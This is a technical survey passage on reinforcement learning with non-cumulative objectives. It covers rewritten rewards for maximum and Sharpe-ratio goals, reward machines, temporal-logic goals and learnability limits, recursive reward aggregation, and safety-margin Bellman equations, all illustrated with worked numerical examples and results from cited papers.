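The new rewards add up to 11, the highest original reward on the route. The two values match in every run, so they also match on average for every policy. Any algorithm for ordinary rewards can therefore work on the new problem unchanged, and it keeps any guarantees it had.

The previous section's reward u(h·t) − u(h) was also a change in score, but computing it could require the whole history. Nägele and colleagues replace the history with a short summary for many common scores:

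| Score of a run | Summary to add to the state | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Best reward so far | Any improvement on the best |
| Minimum | Worst reward so far | Any drop below the worst, as a negative number |
| Product | Product so far | Change in the product |
| Mean | Total so far and number of steps | Change in the mean |
| Mean divided by standard deviation | Mean, mean of the squares, and number of steps | Change in the ratio |

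The stock, which tracks accumulated reward for goals such as reaching a target, is another summary of this kind.

Without the summary, an agent can make the wrong choice, as in this two-step problem. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise, and its score is the lower of the two rewards. After a 1, the gamble is better, with an expected score of 0.7 against 0. After a −1, the certain 0 is better, with a score of −1 against an expected −1.1 for the gamble. An agent that remembers the first reward can make the better choice each time and score −0.15 on average. An earlier method by Wei Cui and Wei Yu, which changes the learning rule but adds nothing to the state, always picks the certain 0 and scores −0.5 on average.

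The recipe works only when the goal scores each run separately. It cannot handle the delivery firm's quota on average emissions, because that average is taken across runs.

### The effect of discounting

Nägele and colleagues develop the recipe for finite runs without discounting, but many standard algorithms discount by default. With γ = 0.9, route B's rewritten rewards have a discounted sum of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1. A route with original rewards of 10, 0 and 0 receives its whole rewritten reward at the first step, so its discounted sum is 10. The agent therefore prefers a peak of 10 at step one to a peak of 11 at step three, although the designer asked for the highest peak.

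The figure of 9.1 is the expected maximum reward if 1 − γ is the chance that the run ends after each step. On route B, the run ends before the third step with probability 0.19, leaving a best reward of 1, and reaches the reward of 11 with probability 0.81, so the expected maximum is 0.19 × 1 + 0.81 × 11 = 9.1. Discounting is therefore correct for a chemist whose funding might stop at any time, but not for one with a fixed number of trials.

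In a task of limited length, the simplest way to cancel the discount is to set γ to 1. A designer could also divide the reward at step t by γᵗ, but the state must then include the time step. At γ = 0.9, this division multiplies the reward at t = 100 by more than 37,000, which would make learning very unstable.

### Experiments with the rewritten reward

Nägele and colleagues tested the recipe in control, finance and search problems. Most experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular policy gradient algorithm, for both the new reward and a conventional one.

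In the control task, two agents landed a simulated spacecraft in gusty wind. One was penalized for its highest speed during the flight, and the baseline was penalized for its squared speed at every step. Across a range of penalty sizes, the agent penalized for its highest speed consistently achieved a better trade-off between top speed and landing reward.

In the finance task, the agent divided its money among 11 sectors of the American stock market. Its score was the Sharpe ratio, the mean of its daily returns divided by their standard deviation. The baseline used an older approximation that splits the ratio into rewards for single steps.

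| Average Sharpe ratio | Exact ratio as objective | Approximation as objective |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | 13.33 | 10.51 |
| Evaluation year | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| Test year | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The exact objective gave clearly better results on the data the agents trained on, but the advantage vanished on later years because the agents had fitted their strategies to the particular history they saw. Better optimization of the right objective doesn't help if the training environment is a poor match for the real one.

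In the search tasks, an agent repeatedly modifies an object, such as a quantum circuit, to reduce its cost, and the designer wants the lowest-cost version found at any point. Suppose the cost starts at 10, rises to 12, falls to 7 and ends at 9. An ordinary reward equal to each reduction in cost gives −2, 5 and −2, a total of 1. The new reward counts only improvements on the lowest cost so far, so it gives 0, 3 and 0, a total of 3. The agent therefore doesn't need to learn when to stop, and it loses no reward by passing through a worse version on the way to a better one.

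Nägele and colleagues first tested this on a small artificial problem in which the agent had to accept a higher cost before it could reach the lowest one. The record-based agent learned much faster. Its gradient estimates were less noisy early in training, and they also pointed in a somewhat different direction, so the gain came from more than noise reduction.

The conventional agent needed about twice as many training steps as the record-based agent to reach the best performance at simplifying diagrams of quantum processes. The record-based agent also kept its actions more varied for longer, which fits the idea that it explores more.

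In quantum error correction, the gains depended on the task. The researchers compared average performance over all of training, so both fast learning and good final results raised the score. In five searches for new codes, the two objectives differed by less than 1%. In five tasks that prepared states of a known code, the record-based agent did 3% to 62% better on average, although in two of the five the gain was smaller than its reported spread. The researchers took most of their algorithm settings from work that had tuned them for conventional rewards, so the comparison probably didn't favour the new method.

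### What the rewriting costs

A larger state gives the agent more to learn. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 12, the best reward so far has 13 possible values, so a table of state values may need up to 13 times as many entries. A neural network can often generalize across these 13 values, but it still has to learn how they affect the best action.

The rewards can also be rare. Once an agent has set a good record, most steps earn no reward, even if they bring it closer to an improvement. Nägele and colleagues found that learning started slowly in search problems with many hundreds of steps, probably because an untrained agent mostly makes its solution worse and so earns zero reward for nearly the whole run. They suggest starting with short runs and lengthening them during training.

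Some scores can't be computed from a short summary of past rewards. The median reward, for example, needs a long one because almost any early reward could still turn out to be the middle one. A designer can always add the full list of rewards to the state, so every score of a finite run can in principle be rewritten as an ordinary reward. But the state then grows with each step, and the agent rarely sees the same state twice.

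### Reward machines

Many goals depend on the order of events. An office robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if it picked up the coffee first. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe such goals with a reward machine, which has a finite number of internal states. Events in the environment move it from one state to another, and its current state determines what the agent earns. The coffee task needs two states:

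| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Robot reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Robot reaches the office | No coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | Task over | 1 |

Arriving at the office earns 0 or 1 depending on what happened before, so the reward is not Markov if the state is only the robot's position. It becomes Markov if the state also includes the machine state. An ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning can then learn the task by estimating the value Q(s, u, a) of each action a at position s and machine state u.

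The designer can speed this up by giving the agent the machine as well as the rewards. If the robot enters the office without coffee, with Q-learning alone it would learn only that this step earned nothing. But the agent can also check the machine's other state and see that the same step with coffee would have earned 1 and finished the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore update the values for every machine state after every real step, so the robot may already know the way to the office when it first finds the coffee.

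These imagined experiences are accurate because the machine state affects only the reward, not how the robot moves. Q-learning with them therefore still converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The method requires a reliable detector for each event, such as a sensor that registers when the robot has the coffee.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried splitting the task into parts, with a separate policy for each move between machine states. This method often learned faster at first but settled on worse solutions. For example, the policy for fetching coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine, even if another one is closer to the office.

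In a grid-world office with four tasks, the agent with shared experience learned optimal solutions to all of them, and did so much faster than ordinary Q-learning on the same pairs of states. The gap was larger in a grid world modelled on the video game Minecraft, where rewards were rarer. In a simulated physical task, a running robot had to go back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. By the end of training, it averaged 9 laps with shared experience and about 6 with separate policies, which ran at full speed to each point and then overshot it.

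The result reversed when the robot had to pass a series of markers and earned its large reward only at the last one. Sharing experience across imagined machine states was unreliable and didn't help much, because the robot almost never reached the end from any of them. The separate policies got a signal at every marker and reached the end in fewer than 90 steps. Both methods took more computing time per step than the baseline, since each real step leads to several updates.

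A program can also use the machine to add intermediate rewards automatically. It assigns each machine state u a number Φ(u), with 0 for the end of the task, and adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward for moving from u to u′. In the discounted sum, these additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so they change every policy's return by the same amount and don't affect the ranking of policies. With γ = 0.9 and the numbers that Toro Icarte and colleagues compute for the coffee task, a robot that never finds coffee collects an extra 0.09 per step, which adds up to 0.9 after discounting. A robot that immediately ends the task by breaking a decoration collects the same 0.9 at once. The extra rewards helped ordinary Q-learning and shared experience in the grid worlds, but not in the continuous tasks.

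The main limit of a reward machine is its finite number of states. It can count to three with a few states, but it can't count without an upper bound. The summaries of Nägele and colleagues can be arbitrary numbers, so they can hold a running total or a maximum. Reward machines are more convenient for sequences, loops and conditions.

### Goals in temporal logic

A designer can also write the goal as a formula and let a program build the machine. Linear temporal logic, which computer scientists first used for checking that systems behave correctly, adds words about time to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "eventually", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, give examples from standard control problems:

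| Task | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | G up | The pole always stays up |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | F goal | The car eventually reaches the goal |
| Swing up a pendulum | F G up | From some time on, the pendulum stays up forever |

The agent's objective is the probability that its run satisfies the formula. A formula is often easier to write correctly than numerical rewards. Subramani and colleagues show that this kind of objective can express some rankings that reward machines cannot, and vice versa.

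A program can translate each formula into an automaton, a finite machine that follows the run step by step. In a Büchi automaton, some transitions are accepting, and the run satisfies the formula if the automaton makes accepting transitions infinitely often. For "F goal", the automaton stays in its initial state until the agent reaches the goal and then makes accepting transitions forever. The pair of environment state and automaton state again gives the agent the memory it needs. Goals that such automata can check are called ω-regular, and they include every goal expressible in linear temporal logic.

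### Why finite data is not enough

The usual standard for a learning guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ. After a limited number of samples, the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. That number may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them. Algorithms can meet this standard for discounted rewards.

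Yang and colleagues use a simple example to show why "eventually reach the goal" can be hard to learn. An agent starts in a room with two buttons. Each press of the correct button opens the door to the goal with probability p, and each press of the other drops the agent into a trap with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. Always pressing the correct button reaches the goal with probability 1, however small p is, while always pressing the other never reaches it. Until the door opens or the agent falls into the trap, it can't tell which button is correct.

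After N presses, the probability that nothing has happened is (1 − p)ᴺ. The agent can then only guess, and in at least one of the two possible arrangements of the buttons it will be wrong at least half the time. To keep the failure rate below δ, it needs

½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is 16 presses if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of presses is enough for every environment.

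Discounting avoids the problem by making the mistake matter little. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.99 and p is one in a million. The expected discounted reward for pressing the correct button is then only about 0.0001, because the agent will probably reach the goal so late that the reward hardly counts. The agent still can't tell which button is correct, but choosing the wrong one lowers its expected discounted reward by less than any reasonable tolerance.

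The same argument applies to "never fall into the trap". Yang and colleagues prove that a formula is PAC-learnable exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "The pole stays up for 100 steps" is therefore learnable, but no fixed number of steps can confirm that "the pole always stays up".

They also ran several existing algorithms for temporal logic on this example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. The algorithms did learn, but the number of samples they needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. The theorem therefore means that the designer can't know from the number of samples alone whether the agent has learned enough, not that learning will fail in a given environment.

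### Goals that do allow a guarantee

The most direct solution is to add a deadline. The formula "reach the goal within 1,000 steps" can be decided within a fixed number of steps, and for many practical tasks it is closer to what the designer wants. Knowledge of the environment also helps. If the designer in the button example knows that p is at least 0.01, 161 presses are enough for a failure rate of 0.1.

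Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) give a more general condition in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. The discounted sum has this property. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, for example, the steps after the first 66 add less than 0.01 to the return.

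To prove that such objectives are PAC-learnable, Yang and colleagues cut each run off after H steps, treat every possible history as a separate state and give the whole score as a reward at the end. An existing algorithm for finite tasks can then learn the policy. To run this on a computer, we also need a program that approximates the score to any desired accuracy from a finite part of the run. They prove that any objective with such a program is uniformly continuous, so the existence of the program is enough by itself.

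A finite number of samples is provably enough, but that number can be enormous. With 10 states, 4 actions and 66 steps, there are more than 10¹⁰⁵ histories. Reward machines with discounting also meet the condition, but for them the pair of environment state and machine state can replace the full history, and there are far fewer such pairs than histories.

The maximum reward over an unlimited run does not meet the condition. Two runs can agree for a million steps before one reaches a higher reward, so "the best result ever" has the same difficulty as "eventually". The maximum over a fixed number of steps does not have this problem.

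Discounted versions of temporal logic meet the condition too. In one by Bozkurt and colleagues, each accepting state of the automaton gives a reward of 1 − γ₁ and multiplies later rewards by γ₁. Other states give no reward and multiply later rewards by γ₂. A run that is always in accepting states scores 1. With γ₂ = 0.99, a run that reaches them after 100 steps and then stays scores 0.37. As both factors approach 1, the best policy under this score becomes the best policy for the original formula. But the number of samples the guarantee requires also grows without limit, so the designer can have the guarantee only for an approximate goal.

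### Learning from the average reward

Without discounting, an agent can maximize its long-run average reward per step. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that every ω-regular goal has a reward machine that translates it into this form, so that every policy with the best average is also best for the goal. The designer can build the machine without knowing the transition probabilities.

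Rewriting a goal as a reward can require memory. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. After that visit, a successful car drives on forever, so its average reward equals the reward for a step of driving. A car that never stops for petrol has the same average, so no Markov reward can separate the two. A machine that counts the visits as none, one or more than one can separate them by giving a reward of 1 per step while the count is one.

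The same paper gives an algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems with γ approaching 1 and finds an optimal policy in the limit. This is compatible with the impossibility result, because the algorithm comes with no bound on how long it takes.

In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) offer a more practical method for agents that learn from one continuous run and never restart. It is limited to goals that no finite sequence of early steps can rule out, such as "visit the charging station again and again forever". This excludes the petrol goal, which an extra visit at the start would violate. They also assume that the agent can get from any state of the environment to any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

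Even then, the automaton can get stuck. For the goal "eventually stay in room A forever, or eventually stay out of it forever", the automaton has to commit to one option and can't switch. Earlier methods dealt with this by restarting the whole environment. Kazemi and colleagues instead let the agent reset only the automaton, for a penalty. This is harmless because nothing that happened before the reset can spoil a run that succeeds afterwards.

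The agent earns 1 for each accepting transition and learns with differential Q-learning, which subtracts a running estimate r̄ of the average reward instead of discounting:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r − r̄ + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The penalty must be large enough that resetting forever is never worthwhile. If every policy that keeps resetting does so at least once every 50 steps on average, any penalty above 50 is enough. But this frequency depends on the environment, so the designer has to guess a safe value. The proof guarantees convergence to an optimal policy only in the limit and with a suitable penalty.

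Kazemi and colleagues compared the method with two earlier ones that use discounting. For agents that couldn't restart, they tried 200 random settings of each method on each problem, with 10 million training steps per setting. On every problem, some settings of the new method satisfied the goal with probability 1, while on many problems the earlier methods failed with every setting. When the earlier methods could restart and the researchers tuned all three by hand, the results were mixed. On one small grid, the new method took 1 second and the others took 10 and 20, but on a larger grid it took 16 seconds and the others took about 3. The new method therefore mainly helps agents that can't restart. All the problems were small, with at most about 15,000 combined states.

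The method also extends to an agent that must satisfy a formula and, subject to that, earn as much average reward as possible. Such a problem may have no best policy with finite memory. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step for staying at work but must visit a charging station infinitely often, and each visit takes two steps that earn nothing. If it works for k steps between visits, it averages k/(k + 2), which is 0.98 for k = 98 and keeps rising as k grows. Kazemi and colleagues use a reward machine that occasionally switches to a mode with lower rewards until the agent makes an accepting transition. If the switches are rare enough and the penalty for resets is large enough, the best policy comes as close as the designer likes to the highest possible average. In a two-state test where the highest possible average was 1, the agent learned to satisfy the formula with probability 1 and averaged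 0.999.

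## Can the learning rule be changed instead of the reward?

Instead of augmenting the state so that the agent remembers more, a designer can keep the states and rewards as they are and replace the addition in the Bellman equation with another operation. To maximize the largest reward in a run, for example, the agent would learn V(s) = max(r, V(s′)) instead of V(s) = r + V(s′). This works well for the maximum and the minimum in a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible result, but the new equation can give the wrong answer if transitions are random.

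### An initial value, an update and a final step

Tang and colleagues call their version of this idea recursive reward aggregation. An ordinary discounted return can be computed backwards from the end of a run, starting at 0 and replacing the running result x with r + γx for each reward r. Many other aggregation functions can be computed the same way with a different initial value and update, plus a final step that converts the result into a score.

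| Aggregation | Initial value | Update for a reward r | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | m = −∞ | m becomes max(r, m) | m |
| Minimum | m = ∞ | m becomes min(r, m) | m |
| Mean | n = 0, s = 0 | n + 1, s + r | s/n |
| Variance | n = 0, s = 0, q = 0 | n + 1, s + r, q + r² | q/n − (s/n)² |

Computing the mean or variance of the rewards requires several running numbers, which Tang and colleagues call statistics. For the variance, these are the count n, the sum s and the sum of squares q. On route B, with rewards 1, 1 and 11, the calculation starts from the last reward, and (n, s, q) goes from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 11, 121), (2, 12, 122) and (3, 13, 123). The variance is therefore 123/3 − (13/3)² ≈ 22.2.

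These summaries are almost the same as those Nägele and colleagues add to the state, except that these describe the rewards still to come instead of the rewards so far. The agent therefore learns to predict them, and the state stays the same size.

Three standard algorithms need fairly small changes. Q-learning normally stores one value for each pair of state and action, and now it stores statistics. After a step to s′ with reward r, it applies the update to the statistics of every possible next action, converts each result into a score, and moves the stored statistics towards the result with the highest score. For the undiscounted maximum, this becomes

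Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[max(r, maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)) − Q(s, a)].

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each state. It makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning the action turned out better than the critic's estimate. With the ordinary sum, the one-step advantage is r + γV(s′) − V(s). In the modified version, the critic outputs statistics for s′, the algorithm updates them with r and converts them into a score, and the advantage is that score minus the score of s. PPO usually blends advantages over one step, two steps and so on with a shortcut formula that relies on rewards being summed. For a general aggregation function, it may have to compute each advantage separately.

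TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions such as motor forces, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate. The modified version compares the two critics' final scores and keeps the statistics from the critic with the lower score.

### Conditions on the update

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective* (Cui and Yu, 2023) studies the case where the statistic is a single number. Its method is guaranteed to find the best policy only if transitions are deterministic and the update preserves order. Preserving order means that if future x is at least as good as future y, then reward r followed by x is at least as good as r followed by y.

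Order preservation lets the agent settle its last decision first, without knowing what happened earlier. The maximum and minimum have this property, but the mean does not. Suppose an agent earns 0 on its first step and then reaches a junction, where it can finish with one reward of 5 or with three rewards of 4. From the junction onwards, the 5 has the higher mean. Over the whole run, the 5 gives a mean of 2.5 and the three 4s give a mean of 3. An agent that works backwards takes the 5 and ends up with the lower mean for the run, even though nothing is random. Tang and colleagues' theorem about optimal policies doesn't cover this case, because it defines an optimal policy as one that is best from every state, and here no policy is best from both the start and the junction. The variance and the Sharpe ratio can fail in the same way.

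The learning process must also converge. Suppose a state always leads back to itself with a reward of 1. The undiscounted equation for the maximum is then V = max(1, V), which is true for any V of at least 1. An agent that starts with an estimate of 50 will never correct it. With γ = 0.9, the equation V = max(1, 0.9V) has only the solution V = 1, and repeated updates shrink the 50 to 45, 40.5 and eventually 1. The ordinary sum has a similar problem, since a loop with a reward of 0 gives V = V without discounting. *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (2025) notes that discounting makes the solution unique because the update becomes a contraction, which shrinks the gap between any two estimates by at least a fixed factor. Tang and colleagues prove that other aggregation functions also have a unique solution if their update is a contraction. In a task of fixed length, the designer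 can omit the discount because the calculation starts from a known end.

Cui and Yu tested their method mainly on the minimum, which suits any process that is only as good as its weakest part, such as a data network or a chain of reasoning. A network path with link speeds of 8, 3 and 9 can carry only 3, so a path with speeds of 5, 6 and 5 is better. They used the modified update to find the fastest single path through a network, and to choose routes and frequency bands in a wireless network. On the wireless problem, their method learned from single steps, which was noticeably faster and more stable than an earlier method that learned only from complete runs.

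### The swapped expectation

In 2006, Kian Hong Quah and Chai Quek proposed the first reinforcement learning method for the maximum reward, but their derivation swapped the expectation and the maximum. Suppose an agent receives 5 now and then 0 or 10 with equal probability. Its best reward is 5 half of the time and 10 half of the time, so the expected maximum is 7.5. The swapped rule averages the future reward before taking the maximum, which gives max(5, 5) = 5. An agent using this rule would wrongly choose a guaranteed 6 instead.

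Gottipati and colleagues addressed this in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) by taking the maximum separately for each possible next state and only then averaging:

V(s) = E[max(r, γV(s′))].

This solves only part of the problem, because V(s′) is an average over what happens after s′. If the next state reveals whether the reward will be 0 or 10, then V(s′) is 0 or 10 and the rule correctly gives 7.5 (with γ = 1). If the coin is flipped after s′, V(s′) is 5 and the rule gives 5.

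*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives an example where this leads to the wrong policy. After a first reward of 6, one policy receives either 12 or 0 and another receives either 9 or 7, with equal probability in each case. Their expected maximum rewards are 9 and 8, so the first is better, but the rule of Gottipati and colleagues gives them values of 6 and 8. The paper also shows that this rule never overestimates the expected maximum.

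For the minimum, the error goes in the other direction, so a designer who wants to avoid bad moments would get an estimate that is too optimistic. If the reward is 5 now and then 0 or 10 with equal probability, the worst reward is 0 or 5, which averages 2.5, but the swapped rule gives min(5, 5) = 5.

### Remembering the best reward so far

Veviurko and colleagues repair the rule by giving the value function a second input y, the best reward so far. The value v(s, y) is the expected maximum of y and all future rewards. Without discounting, it satisfies

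v(s, y) = E[v(s′, max(r, y))],

with v(s, y) = y at the end of the run. After the reward of 5, y is 5, and the later coin flip gives 5 or 10, so the value is 7.5 as it should be. With discounting, they divide y by γ at every step so that it stays comparable with future rewards. They prove that the discounted update is a contraction even with random transitions.

This combines state augmentation with a new learning rule, and some memory is unavoidable here. An agent could instead learn the whole probability distribution of the future maximum, which would be enough to evaluate a fixed policy correctly. But at the earlier junction, the better choice between a certain 9 and a coin flip for 0 or 16 depends on whether the agent has already earned 12, and no description of future rewards includes that information.

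The experiments suggest that the maximum can be easier to learn than the sum when the real goal is to reach some state. Suppose the goal state gives a reward of 1 at every step and an intermediate state gives 0.5. With γ = 0.99, staying at the goal forever is worth 100 under the sum, and staying at the intermediate state is worth 50. If the agent has already learned the intermediate state's value and its estimate for the goal starts at 0, that estimate needs about 70 full updates to exceed 50. Under the maximum, the goal's estimate reaches 1 after a single update, which is already above the intermediate state's 0.5. Veviurko and colleagues tested a similar chain of five states and randomly skipped up to 90% of the updates for steps into the goal. The advantage of the maximum grew as they skipped more updates.

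They then compared the two objectives in mazes where a ball had to reach a target, with rewards at regular intervals along the way. The versions of PPO and TD3 that maximized the largest reward worked at every spacing. The standard versions tended to settle on worse policies as the rewards became sparser, even with a reward tuned for them. When some of the agent's actions were replaced with random ones, TD3 with the repaired rule still solved the maze, while TD3 with the rule of Gottipati and colleagues was very inconsistent. In two tasks where a robot arm pushes or slides a puck to a target, the new TD3 learned to reach it and standard TD3 failed completely. All these tests counted a run as a success if it reached the target at any point, which is what the maximum objective rewards. An agent that must stay at the target would need a different objective.

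### What recursive aggregation optimises when transitions are random

The coin-flip example separates three quantities that are equal when nothing is random:

| Quantity | Next state reveals the result | Coin flip comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum: E[max(r₀, r₁)] | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Nested value: E[max(r₀, V(s₁))] | 7.5 | 5 |
| Maximum of expected rewards: max(E[r₀], E[r₁]) | 5 | 5 |

Tang and colleagues acknowledge the difference, writing that their PPO, which uses a random policy, effectively optimises the aggregate of expected rewards, here their maximum. They argue that this can also be a useful goal and leave a full treatment of randomness to future work.

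Their published Q-learning update takes the maximum for each sampled next state and averages the results over many samples, so with random transitions it learns the nested value. Their PPO critic trains on the aggregate of all the rewards from a state to the end of a sampled run, so its estimate approaches the expected maximum of the remaining rewards.

But the PPO policy update still doesn't account for earlier rewards, so at the junction it favours the certain reward of 9 even if the agent has already received 12. Therefore, none of these algorithms is guaranteed to maximize the expected maximum reward in a random environment.

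### Experiments with different aggregation functions

Tang and colleagues first trained a Q-learning agent in a 3-by-4 grid, with a small penalty for each step and a reward at the goal. The agent ignored the penalties and took a short path when its objective was the discounted maximum of the rewards, but avoided the squares with the largest penalties when its objective was the minimum.

They also trained TD3 on three simulated physical tasks, with the discounted sum as the baseline and four random seeds for each objective.

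| Task | Discounted maximum | Minimum | Discounted sum minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land a spacecraft | Thrust aggressively, with more hard landings | Descended cautiously | Stayed in the air until the run ended |
| Hop on one leg | Moved aggressively and lost its balance | Avoided using its joints and fell | Moved steadily, with slightly lower rewards |
| Walk on four legs | Ran too fast and rolled over | Stayed low and collapsed | Walked steadily, but with suboptimal overall performance |

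The designers of these tasks wrote the rewards to be added up, so combining them another way can change what they encourage. The hopping robot's lowest reward usually reflected the penalty for moving its joints, so the best way to raise the minimum was to do nothing. The variance penalty lengthened the four-legged robot's runs but discouraged it from exploring behaviour with higher rewards. The spacecraft stayed in the air because landing brings a large reward and crashing a large penalty, and either would raise the variance.

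The largest gain came in the stock-market task that Nägele and colleagues also used. Tang and colleagues trained PPO on five years of data, evaluated it on the next year and tested it on the year after that. They repeated this for ten overlapping periods with five random seeds.

| Method | Average Sharpe ratio in test years | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate ratio, split into step rewards | 0.29 | 1.22 |
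| Exact ratio, with the rewritten reward of Nägele and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Exact ratio, with recursive aggregation | 1.12 | 0.92 |

The new method was the best or close to the best in eight of the ten test years, but the standard deviations are larger than the gaps between the averages. Both of the better methods use the exact ratio, so the gap between them must come from the learning method, its settings or chance. Tang and colleagues tuned PPO's settings for the task, which may have helped their method. The Sharpe ratio also doesn't preserve order, so the backward calculation isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

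### Learning from the worst moment

In safety engineering, Hamilton-Jacobi analysis gives each state a margin q(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The margin is negative if the agent has hit something. The value of a state is the smallest margin over the rest of the run, assuming the agent acts as well as possible. A positive value means the agent can stay safe forever. The more common approach limits the expected total of penalties, so it can allow an occasional crash.

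A reach-avoid problem adds a goal, which the agent must reach without hitting a hazard on the way. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, give its Bellman equation for deterministic transitions. If r(s) is positive only at the goal, then

V(s) = min{q(s), max{r(s), maxₐ V(s′)}}.

The maximum lets the agent count the goal now or continue towards a better result, and the minimum caps the value at the current margin. Suppose a robot passes through three positions and stops at the third:

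| Position | Goal r | Margin q | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The value at the start is positive, so the robot reaches the goal safely. The agent needs no memory, because both operations preserve order and nothing is random.

The agent needs memory if it must visit two goals in either order, because at a junction between them the right direction depends on which goal it has already visited. It also needs memory if it must stay safe after reaching its goal. Sharpless and colleagues prove that both problems decompose into simpler ones. For the second, the agent first learns V_A(s), the best margin it can maintain forever from s. It then solves an ordinary reach-avoid problem in which min{r(s), V_A(s)} replaces r(s), so a goal counts only if the agent can remain safe afterwards. In simulated tasks such as flying a fighter jet into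 a target area without crashing later, their version of PPO was safer, faster and more often successful than the penalty-based and earlier Hamilton-Jacobi methods they tested.

These equations also need discounting to become contractions. For the safety margin alone, the usual form is

V(s) = (1 − γ)q(s) + γ min{q(s), maxₐ V(s′)}.

This can hide a future danger. Suppose the margin stays at 5 until the agent unavoidably crashes in n steps, and then stays at −1. The agent's current value is 5 − 6γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, this is positive when the crash is two or more steps away, and with γ = 0.99, when it is 19 or more steps away. The sign of the value is therefore reliable only if γ is very close to 1.

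*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of value with ordinary task rewards. The agent learns a safety value for its current policy and uses it to cap the value of the task, so that a large reward can't make up for a poor margin. Because the cap compares rewards with margins, the designer has to put them on a similar scale. Each update is a contraction if the other value stays fixed, but a tiny change in the task value can switch the agent's preferred action and make the safety value jump. The algorithm therefore learns the safety value on a faster timescale than the combined value, and Rao and colleagues prove that this converges in finite environments. In simulated control tasks with an adversary disturbing the agent, training was stable and the trained agents had almost no safety violations, though this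 doesn't mean that they were safe during training.

Their safety equation averages over random next states before taking the minimum, so it swaps the order of the expectation and the minimum. Suppose the current margin is 5 and the next is equally likely to be 10 or −2. The average next margin is 4, and the minimum of 5 and 4 gives an undiscounted value of 4, even though half of the runs crash. If an adversary chooses the next state instead, the value is correctly −2. The designer should therefore let the adversary control any randomness that could cause a crash.

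### Average reward

For an agent that runs forever, the designer can replace the discounted sum with the average reward per step. As Cui and Yu point out, methods for this objective still add rewards in the Bellman equation. Like the differential Q-learning of Kazemi and colleagues, they also subtract the long-run average r̄:

V(s) = E[r − r̄ + V(s′)].

V(s) now measures how much more the agent collects by starting in s than it would from a typical starting point. Suppose an agent alternates between state 1, which gives a reward of 0, and state 2, which gives 2. The average reward is 1 per step, and the equations are V(1) = −1 + V(2) and V(2) = 1 + V(1). Both hold whenever V(2) is 1 more than V(1), so adding the same number to both values gives another solution. This doesn't affect the agent's choice of actions, which depends only on differences between values.

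Convergence is harder without a discount factor to shrink errors. If the agent starts with both values at 0 and repeatedly replaces each with the right-hand side of its equation, the difference between them alternates between 2 and 0 instead of settling at the correct value of 1. In this example, a learning rate of 1/2, which moves each value halfway to its target, gives the correct difference after one update. The agent usually has to learn r̄ as well. A single average describes the whole environment only if the agent can't get stuck in a part with a different average.

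### Hyperbolic discounting

Many people prefer $10 today to $15 tomorrow but would rather have $15 in 11 days than $10 in 10 days. Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal, because one extra day always multiplies the value by the same γ. Hyperbolic discounting can. It gives a reward after t days a weight of 1/(1 + t):

| Choice | Value of 10 | Value of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 today or 15 tomorrow | 10.00 | 7.50 |
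| 10 in 10 days or 15 in 11 days | 0.91 | 1.25 |

An agent with these preferences plans to wait for the 15, but on the tenth day it takes the 10. The agent in the earlier example that kept postponing work has the same problem.

No order-preserving Bellman update on the original states can produce the reversal. If the agent prefers a reward of 10 now to 15 tomorrow, delaying both by ten days applies the same update ten times to each, so the agent still prefers the 10. A designer who wants the reversal must give up the usual Bellman equation or let the agent keep track of time.

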